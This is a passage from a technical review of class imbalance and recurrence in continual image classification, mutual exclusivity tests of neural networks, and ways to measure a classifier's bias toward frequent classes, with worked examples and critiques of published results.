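The steepness of the curve also matters. Gandhi and colleagues raised b from 1 to about 1.3, 1.7 and 2, which reduced the share of images the oldest classes had in the tenth phase from 10 percent to 5, 2 and 1 percent. On SplitCIFAR-100, the power law was more accurate than replay at every setting, though at 1 percent its accuracy was only 0.289, against 0.264 for replay. On SplitTinyImageNet, the two were level at 2 percent, and at 1 percent replay was more accurate, with 0.171 against 0.161. The power law also did worse than a method that replays artificial examples when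 each CIFAR-100 class had only a tenth or a fifth of its images.

Exponential recurrence was slightly ahead of the power law after four phases of SplitCIFAR-100 (0.595 against 0.589) and then fell behind. Much of this follows from giving both schedules the same total number of images. The exponential uses more of its images on recent classes, and by the tenth phase only about 70 of the first group's 5,000 images are left, compared with 500 under the power law. The result favours a schedule that never quite drops its oldest classes, but it does not show which curve describes human experience.

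### What the comparison tests

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that power-law environments reduce forgetting better than most existing methods. But the power-law environment in these experiments includes old images, and several of the methods in the comparison receive none. One of them, elastic weight consolidation, protects old knowledge by slowing changes to the weights that mattered for earlier classes. It scored 0.079 on SplitCIFAR-100, while a network with no protection scored 0.076. The comparison with these methods shows that training with old images works better than training without them, which is little evidence about the merits of a learning method.

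The fairer comparison is with replay, which presents the same kind of material on a different schedule. If replay kept an equal number of images for every old class throughout, the matched total implies about 136 images per class in each phase. Replay would then have about 12,200 old images in the last phase, compared with 9,600 for the power law. The power law did better with less old material at the end, perhaps because it gave each class more practice soon after its introduction. It did better only on the older classes, where it scored 0.406 to replay's 0.373, and the two were practically equal on the newest ten.

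Adding Learning without Forgetting, which penalises a network for changing its earlier outputs, nearly closed the gap between the two schedules on SplitCIFAR-100 (0.461 against 0.457) but widened it on SplitTinyImageNet (0.289 against 0.235). An engineer who can store images could replay them on the better schedule, whatever the environment supplies. Without stored images, a learner benefits only if classes happen to return at the right rate in its environment.

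The power law here applies to recency and makes overall class frequencies only mildly unequal. With ten phases and b = 1, the oldest classes have 2.9 times as many images over the whole run as the newest. Each phase allowed up to 5,000 training steps regardless of its size, so the ratio in actual draws may have been closer to 6. Each of the oldest classes makes up about 1.3 percent of the images, while the most frequent class in Gandhi and Lake's sampler would take 41 percent of the draws with 100 classes. A steeper recency curve makes the totals more equal, because every class then gets most of its images in its first phase. At b = 2, the oldest classes have only 1.5 times as many images as the newest.

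These results therefore neither justify training with power-law class frequencies nor count against it. The only strong skew in the experiment is within each phase, where the newest classes have up to ten times as many images as the oldest. The network scores 0.636 on the newest classes and 0.406 on the rest. Part of that difference may be frequency bias and part forgetting.

### Random recurrence and rare classes

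Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, let classes return at random instead of on a fixed curve. They build these streams in two ways. The first method divides a dataset into slots, each filled with images of a single class, and puts K slots into every phase without reusing any image. With ten classes and five phases, K = 2 gives the usual design without repetition, K = 10 puts every class into every phase, and values in between give intermediate amounts of repetition. The second method draws the phase in which each class first appears, then gives the class a fixed probability of returning in every later phase. Its streams can be any length, and images can repeat.

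With the second method they built streams of 500 phases in which each class, once introduced, had a 20 percent chance of appearing in any later phase. They compared replay with plain fine-tuning, which trains only on the current phase's data. Replay was about 25 percentage points ahead after 100 phases but only about 7 points ahead after 500, because it had levelled off while fine-tuning kept improving. Early in the stream, accuracy on a class fell to zero as soon as the class was absent, but later drops were smaller. Given a long enough stream, random recurrence can therefore provide much of the benefit of replay.

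That experiment gave every class the same chance of returning. Hemati and colleagues also built unbalanced streams in which frequent classes appeared in every phase after their introduction and rare classes appeared in only about a tenth of those phases. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 when 10 percent of the classes were rare. Only rare classes are missing from the last phase, because frequent classes are always present.

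| Method | Rare classes missing from the last phase | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| Replay, store copies the stream's frequencies | 11.4 | 57.7 |
| Replay, equal store for each class | 30.9 | 59.5 |
| Replay, larger store for rare classes | 52.2 | 60.8 |

Overall accuracy varies by about 3 points between these methods, while accuracy on the missing rare classes varies more than tenfold. On Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuning scored slightly higher overall than the replay that favoured rare classes, 33.5 against 33.0, but its accuracy on the missing rare classes was only 2 percent, compared with 22 percent for the replay. Recurrence protects the classes that return, but replay doesn't automatically help the others, because a store filled at random from a skewed stream has the same skew.

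In a later study, *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025) trained networks on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and then on 99 small phases, in which each of the 100 classes had a 15 percent chance of appearing. When they made these chances unequal, average accuracy fell by less than 3 points for every method. This small drop does not necessarily contradict the earlier results, because the inequality was mild. The chances still averaged about 15 percent, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the classes present in a phase had equal numbers of images. No class appeared in every phase, whereas Hemati and colleagues' frequent classes did. An average over all classes could also hide a loss on the rare ones. Tscheschner and colleagues leave open what happens when the images within a phase are skewed too.

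In their results, the ranking of methods also depended heavily on the stream. Fine-tuning scored 14.2 percent on the standard stream, which has no repetition, and 36.2 percent on the repeating one. PASS, a method that stores a summary of each class instead of its images, fell from 62.1 to 30.2 percent. Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that such summaries are inaccurate when a phase contains only a few of a class's images. The repeating stream also had shorter phases and began with half as many images, so repetition may not be the only cause of these differences.

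Fine-tuning gained from recurrence only when Tscheschner and colleagues restricted the loss to the classes present in the current phase. Without this restriction, every image also pushes down the logits of absent classes, so a class that stays away for long is pushed down repeatedly. Accuracy then collapsed, and the network forgot classes in proportion to how long ago it had last seen them. This setting is the first thing to check when a network neglects rare classes in a recurring stream, because rare classes have the longest absences.

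### Long-tailed phases, ordered and shuffled

*Long-Tailed Class Incremental Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) combined unequal class sizes with phases that never repeat. It used CIFAR-100-LT, whose class sizes decay exponentially. The first phase contained 50 classes, and each of the next ten phases contained five. Classes arrived from largest to smallest in the ordered version and in random order in the shuffled version. Each method could store 20 images per class, and the test set was balanced.

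| Accuracy on CIFAR-100, percent | Equal class sizes | Ordered | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 68.6 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| PODNET | 61.2 | 44.0 | 34.8 |
| LUCIR, nearest-mean version | 59.3 | 44.4 | 37.9 |
| EEIL | 54.2 | 37.5 | 32.4 |

The last three rows show established methods for learning in phases, all with replay. Joint training lost nearly half its accuracy without any phases, so most of the loss comes from the small and unequal classes. The long-tailed set is also only about a fifth of the size of the balanced one, and Liu and colleagues did not include a balanced set of the smaller size. The scoring makes the ordered streams look easier than the shuffled ones, and makes all three methods seem to beat joint training there. Their figures are averages over all phases, and the early tests in an ordered stream cover only large classes, while the figure for joint training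 covers all 100 classes.

Storing images from earlier phases changes the balance further. With equal class sizes, the last phase has 2,500 new images and 1,900 stored ones. In the ordered stream, it has about 26 new images and roughly 1,700 stored ones, because the five newest classes have only five or six images each. Networks that learn in phases usually favour the latest classes, but in this phase those classes supply only 1.5 percent of the training images, so any bias from frequency works against them. A low score on them may mean that the network never learned them, rather than that it forgot them.

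It is harder to establish whether a network also forgets rare classes faster. Liu, Liu and Cui (2024), in *Prior-free Balanced Replay*, trained a network without stored examples on an ordered, long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. (The paper describes its class sizes as a power law, but its formula is exponential.) Accuracy fell more steeply on the rarer classes after their phase had ended. In an ordered stream, rarer classes always come later, so this experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of position. A shuffled stream, repeated with several class orders, puts rare classes early in some runs and late in others.

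More recent networks lose much less accuracy when class sizes are unequal. In *PANDA*, Raghavan, He and Zhu (2025) tested methods built on networks pretrained on very large image collections. They used shuffled CIFAR-100 with ten phases, the same ratio of 100 between the largest and smallest class, and no stored images. RanPAC, which keeps the pretrained network fixed for most of the stream, scored 94.9 percent with equal class sizes and 90.4 percent with long-tailed ones. CoFiMA, which averages network weights across phases, fell from 94.3 to 93.1. Methods that adjust only a small set of added inputs, called prompts, did worse. L2P, for example, fell from 89.2 to 73.3. When Raghavan and colleagues added a further skew inside one phase, RanPAC scored between 88.4 and 90.2.

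Pretraining probably explains the smaller losses. A class with five images in the stream may have had thousands of similar images in the pretraining data, so it was rare only in the data the experimenter controlled. Pretrained networks are therefore a sensible choice for a working system, but they poorly imitate a learner that encounters rare classes for the first time.

None of these streams combines power-law class frequencies with power-law recurrence, but an experimenter can build one that does. The experimenter draws each class's total number of examples from the power law, independently picks a random phase for its first appearance, and spreads the total over that phase and the later ones with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A class with 1,000 examples that first appears in the seventh of ten phases would get 480, 240, 160 and 120 examples in the last four phases. A frequent class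 can then arrive late, which almost never happens when each example is drawn independently.

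## Measuring the bias toward frequent classes

A network can do badly on a rare class simply because it had few examples to learn from. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, trained a network to recognise 1,000 bird species. With 10 photographs of each species, it identified 33.2 percent of the test images. In two other versions, some species had 1,000 photographs each and the rest still had 10. Accuracy on the rare species was 34.2 and 38.6 percent, so it did not fall when other species became more common. Low accuracy on rare classes is therefore weak evidence of frequency bias. To measure the bias, the experimenter has to check which classes the network chooses when it is wrong.

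### Probability given to unseen classes

For classes that were absent from training, Gandhi and Lake's mutual exclusivity score adds up the probability that the model gives to all such classes and averages it over the test inputs:

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₖ P(k | xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are inputs from unseen classes, and k runs over all the unseen classes. Suppose a classifier has outputs for cat, chicken, dog, duck and fox, but its training data had no ducks or foxes. For a duck, it outputs 0.04 for duck and 0.02 for fox. For a fox, it outputs 0.01 for duck and 0.03 for fox. The totals are 0.06 and 0.04, so the score is their mean, 0.05. The output for fox counts even when the input is a duck, because the training data doesn't show which unseen label belongs to which animal.

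A perfect score is 1, but the neutral score depends on the number of unseen classes. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over the five outputs would score 0.40, and one with 10 unseen classes out of 100 would score 0.10. A score of 0.05 is therefore far below neutral in the first case but only moderately below it in the second.

The score also doesn't measure how the remaining probability is divided. In the example, cats, chickens and dogs share 0.95, and the score is the same whether cats get more of it than the other two or all three get equal shares. A low score shows a bias toward familiar classes, but the experimenter also has to compare those classes with each other to show a bias toward frequent ones.

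### A small confusion table

For classes that appeared in training, a confusion table shows which classes the classifier mistakes for which. Suppose a classifier has trained on 600 images of cats, 300 of chickens, 20 of lynxes and 10 of ducks, and the test set has 100 images of each. Each row shows how the classifier labelled the test images of one class.

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled chicken | Labelled lynx | Labelled duck |
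|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 96 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 4 | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| Lynx | 50 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| Duck | 12 | 44 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 150 | 45 | 43 |

The simplest measure compares how often the classifier uses each label with the number of test images in that class. In a test set with 100 cats and 100 ducks, the classifier uses the label "cat" 162 times and "duck" 43 times. This comparison needs a balanced test set. If the test images followed the training frequencies, with 600 cats, 300 chickens, 20 lynxes and 10 ducks, the same error rates would produce about 599, 309, 14 and 7 labels. Those totals look almost right, although the classifier still misses 60 percent of the lynxes and ducks.

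The next measure is the share of tail errors that land in head classes. With cat and chicken as the head, the classifier makes 120 errors on lynxes and ducks, and 114 of them, or 95 percent, are "cat" or "chicken". Li and Zhang (2025), in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, divide by all tail images instead of by the errors, which gives 57 percent here. They call this the False Head Rate and introduce it for cases such as medical diagnosis, where calling a sick patient healthy is worse than the reverse. If a better classifier made half as many errors of each kind, the False Head Rate would halve because the errors would do less harm, but the share of errors would stay at 95 percent because their direction would be the same.

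*Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) counts four kinds of error by removing the correct answers from the table, dividing the rest into blocks at the boundary between old and new classes, and adding up each block. The same procedure works for head and tail classes. In the example, 114 tail examples are misclassified as head classes, 2 head examples as tail classes, 7 head examples as other head classes, and 6 tail examples as other tail classes.

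Errors that assign head-class images to tail classes are worth counting separately because a remedy for rare classes can increase them. *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) counted these errors for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a set of aerial scenes. CLIP made 428 such errors before adaptation and 1,060 after adaptation with a method called CPL. Accuracy on head classes fell from 69.2 to 38.7 percent, while accuracy on tail classes rose only from 56.8 to 60.6 percent.

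### Chance and visual similarity

In the small table, 95 percent of misclassified tail examples get head labels, but some would by chance. A misclassified lynx has three possible wrong labels, two of them head classes, so a classifier that chose evenly among the wrong labels would give head labels to 67 percent of these examples. With 20 head classes out of 100, the share would be 20 percent. If the classifier instead chose wrong labels in proportion to their training frequency, it would label about 98 percent of the misclassified tail examples cat or chicken, slightly more than in the table.

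Similarity is harder to rule out, since lynxes look like cats and ducks look like chickens. *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2022) found that a network trained in the standard way on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 tended to label rare animals as frequent animals and rare man-made objects as frequent man-made objects. Similarity influenced which frequent class the network chose, but it doesn't explain why the network mistook rare classes for frequent ones rather than the reverse.

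The experimenter can check the direction of the errors by comparing each error with its reverse. If errors depended only on how similar the classes are, the classifier would mistake cats for lynxes about as often as lynxes for cats. In the table, it mistakes 1 cat for a lynx and 50 lynxes for cats. With many classes, sorting the table's rows and columns by class frequency makes the imbalance visible, as in *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective* (2021). A biased classifier's errors then fall mostly on one side of the diagonal.

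*Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) attributes two such confusions in CIFAR-100-LT, streetcars classified as buses and whales classified as dolphins, to similarity. The training data had 11 streetcars and 262 buses, and 6 whales and 119 dolphins. The misclassified images produced internal patterns much like those of the frequent class, whereas the correctly classified ones did not. This is good evidence that similarity contributed, but frequency may have contributed too, because it could determine which of two similar classes the network chooses. Counting the buses misclassified as streetcars would help to settle whether it did.

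An error can also be more common than its reverse because the network learned the rare class poorly. A matched run with only 20 images of each animal would keep the shortage of examples but remove the skew. As another check, Van Horn and Perona suggest removing the head classes from the possible answers and measuring accuracy on the tail again. Errors that remain can't be due to competition from the head. But accuracy will rise a little even without a bias toward the head, because there are fewer possible answers.

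### The "dax" task and its synthetic version

In 1988 the psychologists Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel showed children a familiar object, such as a cup, and an unfamiliar one, and asked for "a dax". The children tended to hand over the unfamiliar object. They seemed to assume that an object has only one name, so "dax" couldn't be another word for a cup. This assumption is sometimes wrong, since a Dalmatian is also a dog, and children have to learn to override it.

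Gandhi and Lake turned the task into a test for neural networks. They paired 100 words with 100 objects at random, trained networks on 90 of the pairs, and tested them on the other 10. Each word was a row of 100 numbers, with a 1 in its own position and 0s everywhere else, and the network gave a probability to each of the 100 objects. Every training pair followed a one-to-one rule, so a learner that had learned the rule would give all its probability to the 10 unused objects, though it couldn't know which of them went with which new word.

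They evaluated more than 400 models, varying the layers, activation functions, training algorithms, learning rates and penalties against overconfidence or large weights. None behaved like the ideal learner. The score usually fell during training, and almost all the networks ended up assigning most or all of their probability to familiar objects. The exception was a network with a penalty for confident predictions. Its score stayed at the level of an untrained network, but its predictions for words it had learned also became less confident. In informal trials, using thousands of training pairs made no difference.

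Networks that translate sequences of words did no better. Gandhi and Lake trained them on sequences made from ten pairs, then replaced some of the words with ten new ones. The score fell to zero within a few training iterations.

The synthetic test is clear evidence that standard training doesn't teach the one-to-one rule. It doesn't measure the bias toward frequent classes, because all the familiar words were equally common. It is also a hard test, because the networks had no way to tell that a word was new. Each word had its own set of weights, and training never adjusted those of the 10 test words, which kept their random starting values. Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, raise this objection to other models of written words. They argue that such a test compares learned representations with random ones instead of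 familiar things with new ones.

### The power-law experiment

Gandhi and Lake next asked whether mutual exclusivity would help a learner with realistic data. For translation, they used collections of paired sentences to measure the probability that a new word in the source sentence came with a new word in the translation. From English to German, this probability stayed above 0.9 for about the first 4,000 sentences and above 0.5 for about the first 37,000. A translation system would therefore benefit from expecting new source words to have new translations during much of its early training.

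For images, they used the power-law sampler with weights of 1/c^1.5. They trained a small network on Omniglot in batches of 16 and a larger one, ResNet18, on ImageNet in batches of 256. After each batch they recorded the total probability that the network assigned to classes not yet seen in training, and they compared this with the rate at which new classes were still appearing in the data. The table gives the number of training images after which each quantity fell below a threshold.

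| Quantity | Below 0.2 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of new classes in ImageNet | 1,280 | 8,448 | 111,872 |
| Score of the ImageNet classifier | 2,048 | 3,072 | 8,960 |
| Rate of new classes in Omniglot | 24,304 | 99,248 | 160,608 |
| Score of the Omniglot classifier | 2,144 | 22,912 | 43,328 |

The ImageNet classifier fell below 0.05 after 8,960 images, while the data's rate did so only after 111,872. Gandhi and Lake conclude that classifiers stop predicting new classes too early and are poorly suited to lifelong learning. At the threshold of 0.2, however, the data's rate fell first, after 1,280 images compared with 2,048 for the classifier. The classifier crossed the three thresholds after 8, 12 and 35 batch updates, and by then it had probably learned little about the images beyond which labels were common.

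### Checking the comparison

The conclusion depends on the data's rate, which Gandhi and Lake define in their appendix as the share of unused images that belong to new classes. The chance that the next draw is from a new class, U(t), is much lower. These are its values at the moments when the classifiers crossed each threshold:

| Classifier's score falls below | Chance that the next image is from a new class, ImageNet | The same chance, Omniglot |
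|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.9% |

At every threshold, the classifier gave new classes two to seven times the actual probability that the next image would belong to one. That probability was 0.11 percent after 111,872 images, when the paper puts the ImageNet rate at 5 percent. The classifiers were trained on the stream, so the stream's own rate is the fair standard for a learner that can't tell new images from old ones.

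The appendix's description doesn't fully account for the published numbers either. With 1,000 classes and an exponent of 1.5, new classes would make up about 86 percent of the unused ImageNet images after 1,280 draws, 61 percent after 8,448 and 6.5 percent after 111,872. The paper reports 20, 10 and 5 percent. Only the last figure is close, so it remains unclear exactly how the published numbers were calculated.

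The scores may still support a weaker conclusion, that the classifiers fail to recognise novelty. A learner that recognised an image as new should give nearly all its probability to new classes, however rare they are in the stream. If the classifiers' scores come from images of new classes, as the formula requires, then 0.05 is a serious failure. But the appendix describes the classifier's score as coming from all the remaining images, which would include images of familiar classes, so this conclusion is also in some doubt.

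Gandhi and Lake also estimated how much a learner would gain from recognising new classes. They gave an Omniglot network an oracle that always correctly signalled whether an image came from a new class. When it did, they added a constant to the logits of all unseen classes. Raising the constant from 0 to 5 lowered the loss on the first image of each new class, and larger constants made no further difference.

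The loss had to fall, because the correct answer was always among the classes that received the addition. It also had to level off, because the addition can raise the total probability of those classes no higher than 1. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies its exponential by about 148. If the unseen classes had a total probability of 0.05, this would raise it to 0.89 and lower the loss by 2.9, out of a possible 3.0. The rest of the loss comes from not knowing which new class is correct, which the constant doesn't change. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a perfect novelty detector, without the false alarms that a real one would produce.

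In their discussion, Gandhi and Lake suggest extending mutual exclusivity from new inputs to rare ones, and remark that models map rare examples to frequent ones. Their experiments didn't test this, because they measured the probability of unseen classes, not accuracy on tail classes that had already appeared. They also report no confusion table. Showing that power-law training makes classifiers mistake rare classes for frequent ones requires the measurements from the lynx and duck example.

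### Later tests of mutual exclusivity

In later experiments, some networks did choose new objects for new words more often than chance. Nortje and colleagues trained a network on spoken words and photographs from 13 familiar classes, then played it a new word and showed it one familiar and one new object. It chose the new object in 56 to 60 percent of trials, depending on how much pretraining it had, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

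They also tested simpler explanations for this modest preference. These figures are for the version with the strongest preference, at 60.3 percent. With two new objects, the network chose the right one 49.9 percent of the time, so it had not learned the new words during training. Given a new word that matched neither object, it still chose the new object in 58.4 percent of trials. Given a familiar word, it chose the familiar object in 82.9 percent, so it wasn't just choosing new objects regardless of the word.

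Part of the contrast with Gandhi and Lake may come from the design of Nortje and colleagues' network, which has no fixed list of classes. It rates how well a word and an image match, so it has no unused outputs for training to suppress. It can also place a new word sensibly among the sounds it knows. Training had spread the familiar classes apart, and new words ended up closer to new images than to familiar ones.

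Similarity between words skewed some of the results. When the new word was "bus" and the familiar object was a boat, the network chose the boat in 91 percent of trials. The words "bus" and "boat" begin with the same consonant, and the network's representations of them were close together. The network also chose the boat for "bench" and "buck", and the cat for "cake". The average of 60 percent therefore includes words for which the network strongly and wrongly preferred the familiar object.

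In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneață, Nortje and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a stronger network. It matched familiar words almost perfectly and chose the new object for a new word in 66 to 68 percent of trials. Training on two languages usually weakened this preference, as it does in many studies of bilingual children, but adding Dutch to French strengthened it slightly. The familiar classes were very uneven in size, with about 67,000 images of dogs and 47 of scissors across the three languages. Comparing how often the network matched new words to dogs and to scissors would test for frequency bias.

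Text alone does not seem to be enough to produce mutual exclusivity. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children. The models were given a sentence introducing a ball and a cup, then one naming the ball, and had to complete "this is a". Under mutual exclusivity, "ball" should become less likely. Instead, naming an object made its name more likely in at least 85 percent of cases for every combination of model size and training length.

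Cacioli's control is also useful for other tests, which could otherwise mistake a resemblance between invented words for mutual exclusivity. In a version with invented words, the models preferred the invented word to the familiar one in 2.7 of 8 items on average. When the sentence contained no familiar object, and so nothing to exclude, they did so in 6.0 of 8, because reading one invented word had made another more likely.

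Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, tested larger models that handle both images and text. They rendered rooms containing toys from 105 everyday categories and objects from a set of 64 invented shapes, and asked each model to locate "the dax". They counted only cases where the model had recognised the familiar objects. Their score is the share of answers that pick the new object minus the share that pick a familiar one, divided by the sum of the two shares, so it runs from −1 to 1.

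| Model | One familiar object | Two familiar objects |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| F-LMM | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| LISA | 0.03 | −0.42 |
| Sa2VA | −0.04 | −0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 | −0.06 | −0.42 |
| OMG-LLaVA | −0.11 | −0.68 |
| Random choice among the objects | 0 | −0.33 |

Thai and colleagues emphasise that scores fall by 0.46 on average when a second familiar object is present. Much of this drop comes from how the score is calculated. A model that picked an object at random would score 0 with one familiar object and −0.33 with two, because with two it would be wrong twice as often as right. Compared with that −0.33, CogVLM still clearly prefers the new object, F-LMM is close to chance, and the other four do worse. Gemini's score is based on few answers, because it gave no location for the new object nearly 90 percent of the time.

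In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), Tür, Kamath and colleagues showed five models a picture with an invented name, then asked for the best name for an altered version of it. The models used the invented name least for familiar objects such as chairs and most for objects that resembled nothing real. Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity, since a chair already has a name. But a preference for common words would have the same effect, because "chair" is far more frequent in the training data than any invented word. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing familiar objects that have common names with familiar objects that have uncommon ones.

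### Horses, turkeys and wild boar

NACTI contains 3.7 million photographs taken by camera traps (automatic cameras) in North America and sorted into 48 kinds of animal. More than half show domestic cows. In *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset*, Liu and Burghardt (2025) further trained a pretrained network on these photographs, using several methods meant to help rare classes. The best version correctly identified 99.4 percent of the test images and 99.2 percent of those from rare classes. Its accuracy was 52.6 percent on nine of the rare species in ENA-Detection, a different camera-trap collection.

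The network identified none of the 63 horses in the second collection. It labelled 28 of them as cows and 19 as red deer, both head classes, and the rest as coyotes, cougars, bears and other animals. Liu and Burghardt attribute the errors to an interaction between class imbalance and differences between the training and test photographs. The horses in the training set were often blurred or partly hidden. Many in the test set appeared at night, in unusual poses or only in part, and the network nearly always chose a frequent class when the photograph didn't show the whole animal.

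The network labeled 75 percent of the misclassified horse images as cows or red deer, compared with the 4 percent expected if the errors were spread evenly over the 47 wrong labels. Class frequency can't explain all of the difference. Liu and Burghardt had limited every class to 100,000 images, leaving 816,495 in total, so cows and red deer together made up at most 24 percent of the training data. Their share of the errors was about three times as large, presumably because horses resemble other large hoofed animals, especially when only part of the body is visible.

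The pattern was different for wild turkeys. The network misidentified all 427 of them, most often as "unidentified bird" (193 images), which is a reasonable mistake. It labelled 113 as wild boar, 19 as red deer and 15 as cows. These three head classes received 34 percent of the errors, close to their maximum possible share of the training data, 37 percent. A turkey doesn't look much like a boar, so frequency is a more plausible explanation here than similarity, although dark or partly hidden birds may have looked less distinctive.

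*Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026) adds more outside collections, including one from Missouri that contains two head classes. Its results for individual species help to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the change of setting.

| Animals | Frequency in training | Test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tail classes | Rare | Same collection as training | 99.2% |
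| Coyote | Rare | ENA-Detection | 87.8% |
| American black bear | Rare | ENA-Detection | 77.1% |
| Horse | Rare | ENA-Detection | 0% |
| Wild turkey | Rare | ENA-Detection | 0% |
| Red deer | Frequent | Missouri | 65.5% |
| Wild boar | Frequent | Missouri | 0.05% |

The network classified rare animals well when the setting stayed the same. This result is too favourable, because the cameras take bursts of nearly identical photographs, and Liu and Burghardt split the images at random between training and testing. But the network also did fairly well in new settings on coyotes and black bears, which were rare, while it misclassified almost all wild boar, which were frequent, mostly as red deer. Rarity was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy to collapse. The change of setting affected rare and frequent animals alike, and the size of the effect varied greatly between species.

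Liu and Burghardt attribute the failure on wild boar partly to the methods used to improve accuracy on rare classes, which make it harder for the network to assign images to frequent classes. They point to the learning-rate schedule, which lowered accuracy on red deer from 71.6 to 65.5 percent. Accuracy on wild boar was already 0 percent without the schedule, so the schedule didn't cause that failure.

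Researchers could separate the causes more directly by retraining the network with only as many red deer images as horse images, then testing it on both old and new cameras. The results would show how much rarity adds to the error in each setting. Sorting the test images by whether the whole animal is visible would show how much partial views add.

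## Finding out why a model favours frequent classes

A model may label half of all lynxes "cat" because lynxes are rare and the photographs are unclear, or because it learned almost nothing about lynxes in training. The confusion table can look the same in both cases, even though the first may be a sensible use of the class frequencies.

### The class prior

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class y for an image x:

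P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x)

P(y) is the class prior. P(x | y), the likelihood, is how probable such an image is among images of class y. P(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide the rule for one class by the rule for another:

P(tail | x) / P(head | x) = [P(x | tail) / P(x | head)] · [P(tail) / P(head)]

Suppose an image is 20 times as likely under the tail class as under the head class, but the head class is 100 times as frequent. The odds of the tail class against the head class are then 20 to 100, or 1 to 5. If these are the only two classes, the tail class has probability 1/6, or about 17 percent.

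In a natural test set, five out of six images like this one belong to the head class, so "head" is the right choice. In a balanced test set, the priors are equal and the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of the tail class, so a model that still answers "head" for such images is wrong 20 times out of 21.

For a classifier that has learned these probabilities, the tail logit minus the head logit is the logarithm of the ratio, which is 3.00 from the image plus −4.61 from the prior, or −1.61. Subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit therefore leaves only the evidence from the image, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains in a review of logit adjustment. The experimenter can make this subtraction and score the model again on balanced data. If most tail errors disappear, the prior caused them. The experimenter also has to count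 the head images that now get tail labels, because the subtraction favours tail classes whether or not the image supports them. The subtraction can't be applied to a class with no training examples, since zero has no logarithm.

*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the subtraction removes the bias only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 17 percent of the images with a predicted tail probability of 17 percent belong to the tail. Suppose an image is 5 times as likely under the tail class, and the head is again 100 times as frequent. The correct ratio of tail to head probability is 1 to 20, but an overconfident model that doubles all its logits gives 1 to 400. Removing the prior multiplies this by 100, which gives 1 to 4. The model still chooses the head, although the tail class should now have a probability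 of 83 percent.

A ranking check avoids this problem. The prior adds the same constant to the difference between the lynx and cat logits for every image, so it can't change the order of the images. The experimenter calculates this difference for every lynx and cat in the test set, then measures how often a randomly chosen lynx scores higher than a randomly chosen cat. A result near 100 percent means the network separates the two animals well and only the cut-off between them is in the wrong place. A result near 50 percent means its scores don't help tell them apart.

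### Outputs for classes that never appear

The prior of an absent class is zero, and training pushes the model's probability for it toward zero as well. For an image of class y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

where z is a logit and p a probability. To find the slope with respect to the logit of class k, differentiate the two terms separately. The second gives e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which is the softmax probability p_k. The first gives −1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Together they give the slope that drives training, the probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

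A class that never appears never receives the −1, so its slope is always positive. Every training step therefore pushes its logit down, though less strongly as p_k shrinks.

If only the bias term changed, an unseen class's probability would fall slowly. With 1,000 classes, a starting probability of 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, halving it would take about 10,000 steps. But the weights change too. The last layer computes each class's logit from the image's features (the numbers the earlier layers produce) and a list of weights for that class, called its weight vector. Each step moves an unseen class's weight vector away from the current image's features. Other images share many of those features, so the class's logit falls for them too, including for images of the unseen class itself.

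Gandhi and Lake argue that any classifier trained to maximise the probability of the correct labels should learn to give unused outputs low probability, because any probability they receive leaves less for the correct output. They tried removing the bias terms and normalising the weights, but neither reliably produced mutual exclusivity. The gradient suggests that this is because training can still lower an unused output's score by changing its weights when there is no bias term, or by turning its weight vector away from the features when the vector's length is fixed.

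Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this turning in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 after removing all the images of 50 classes but keeping the outputs for those classes. They compared weight vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors of the 50 empty classes started almost at right angles to each other. After 50 epochs their average cosine was 0.998, because every image pushed them the same way and nothing pulled them apart. They also pointed almost directly away from the average of the image features, with a cosine of −0.95.

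The merging was weaker in ResNet18, where the average cosine similarity for 50 empty classes was 0.76 after 1,000 epochs. With a variant of the loss that scores each class separately, the average was 1.00. According to the paper's theory, the gap between the bias terms of used and unused classes grows without limit as the loss approaches its minimum.

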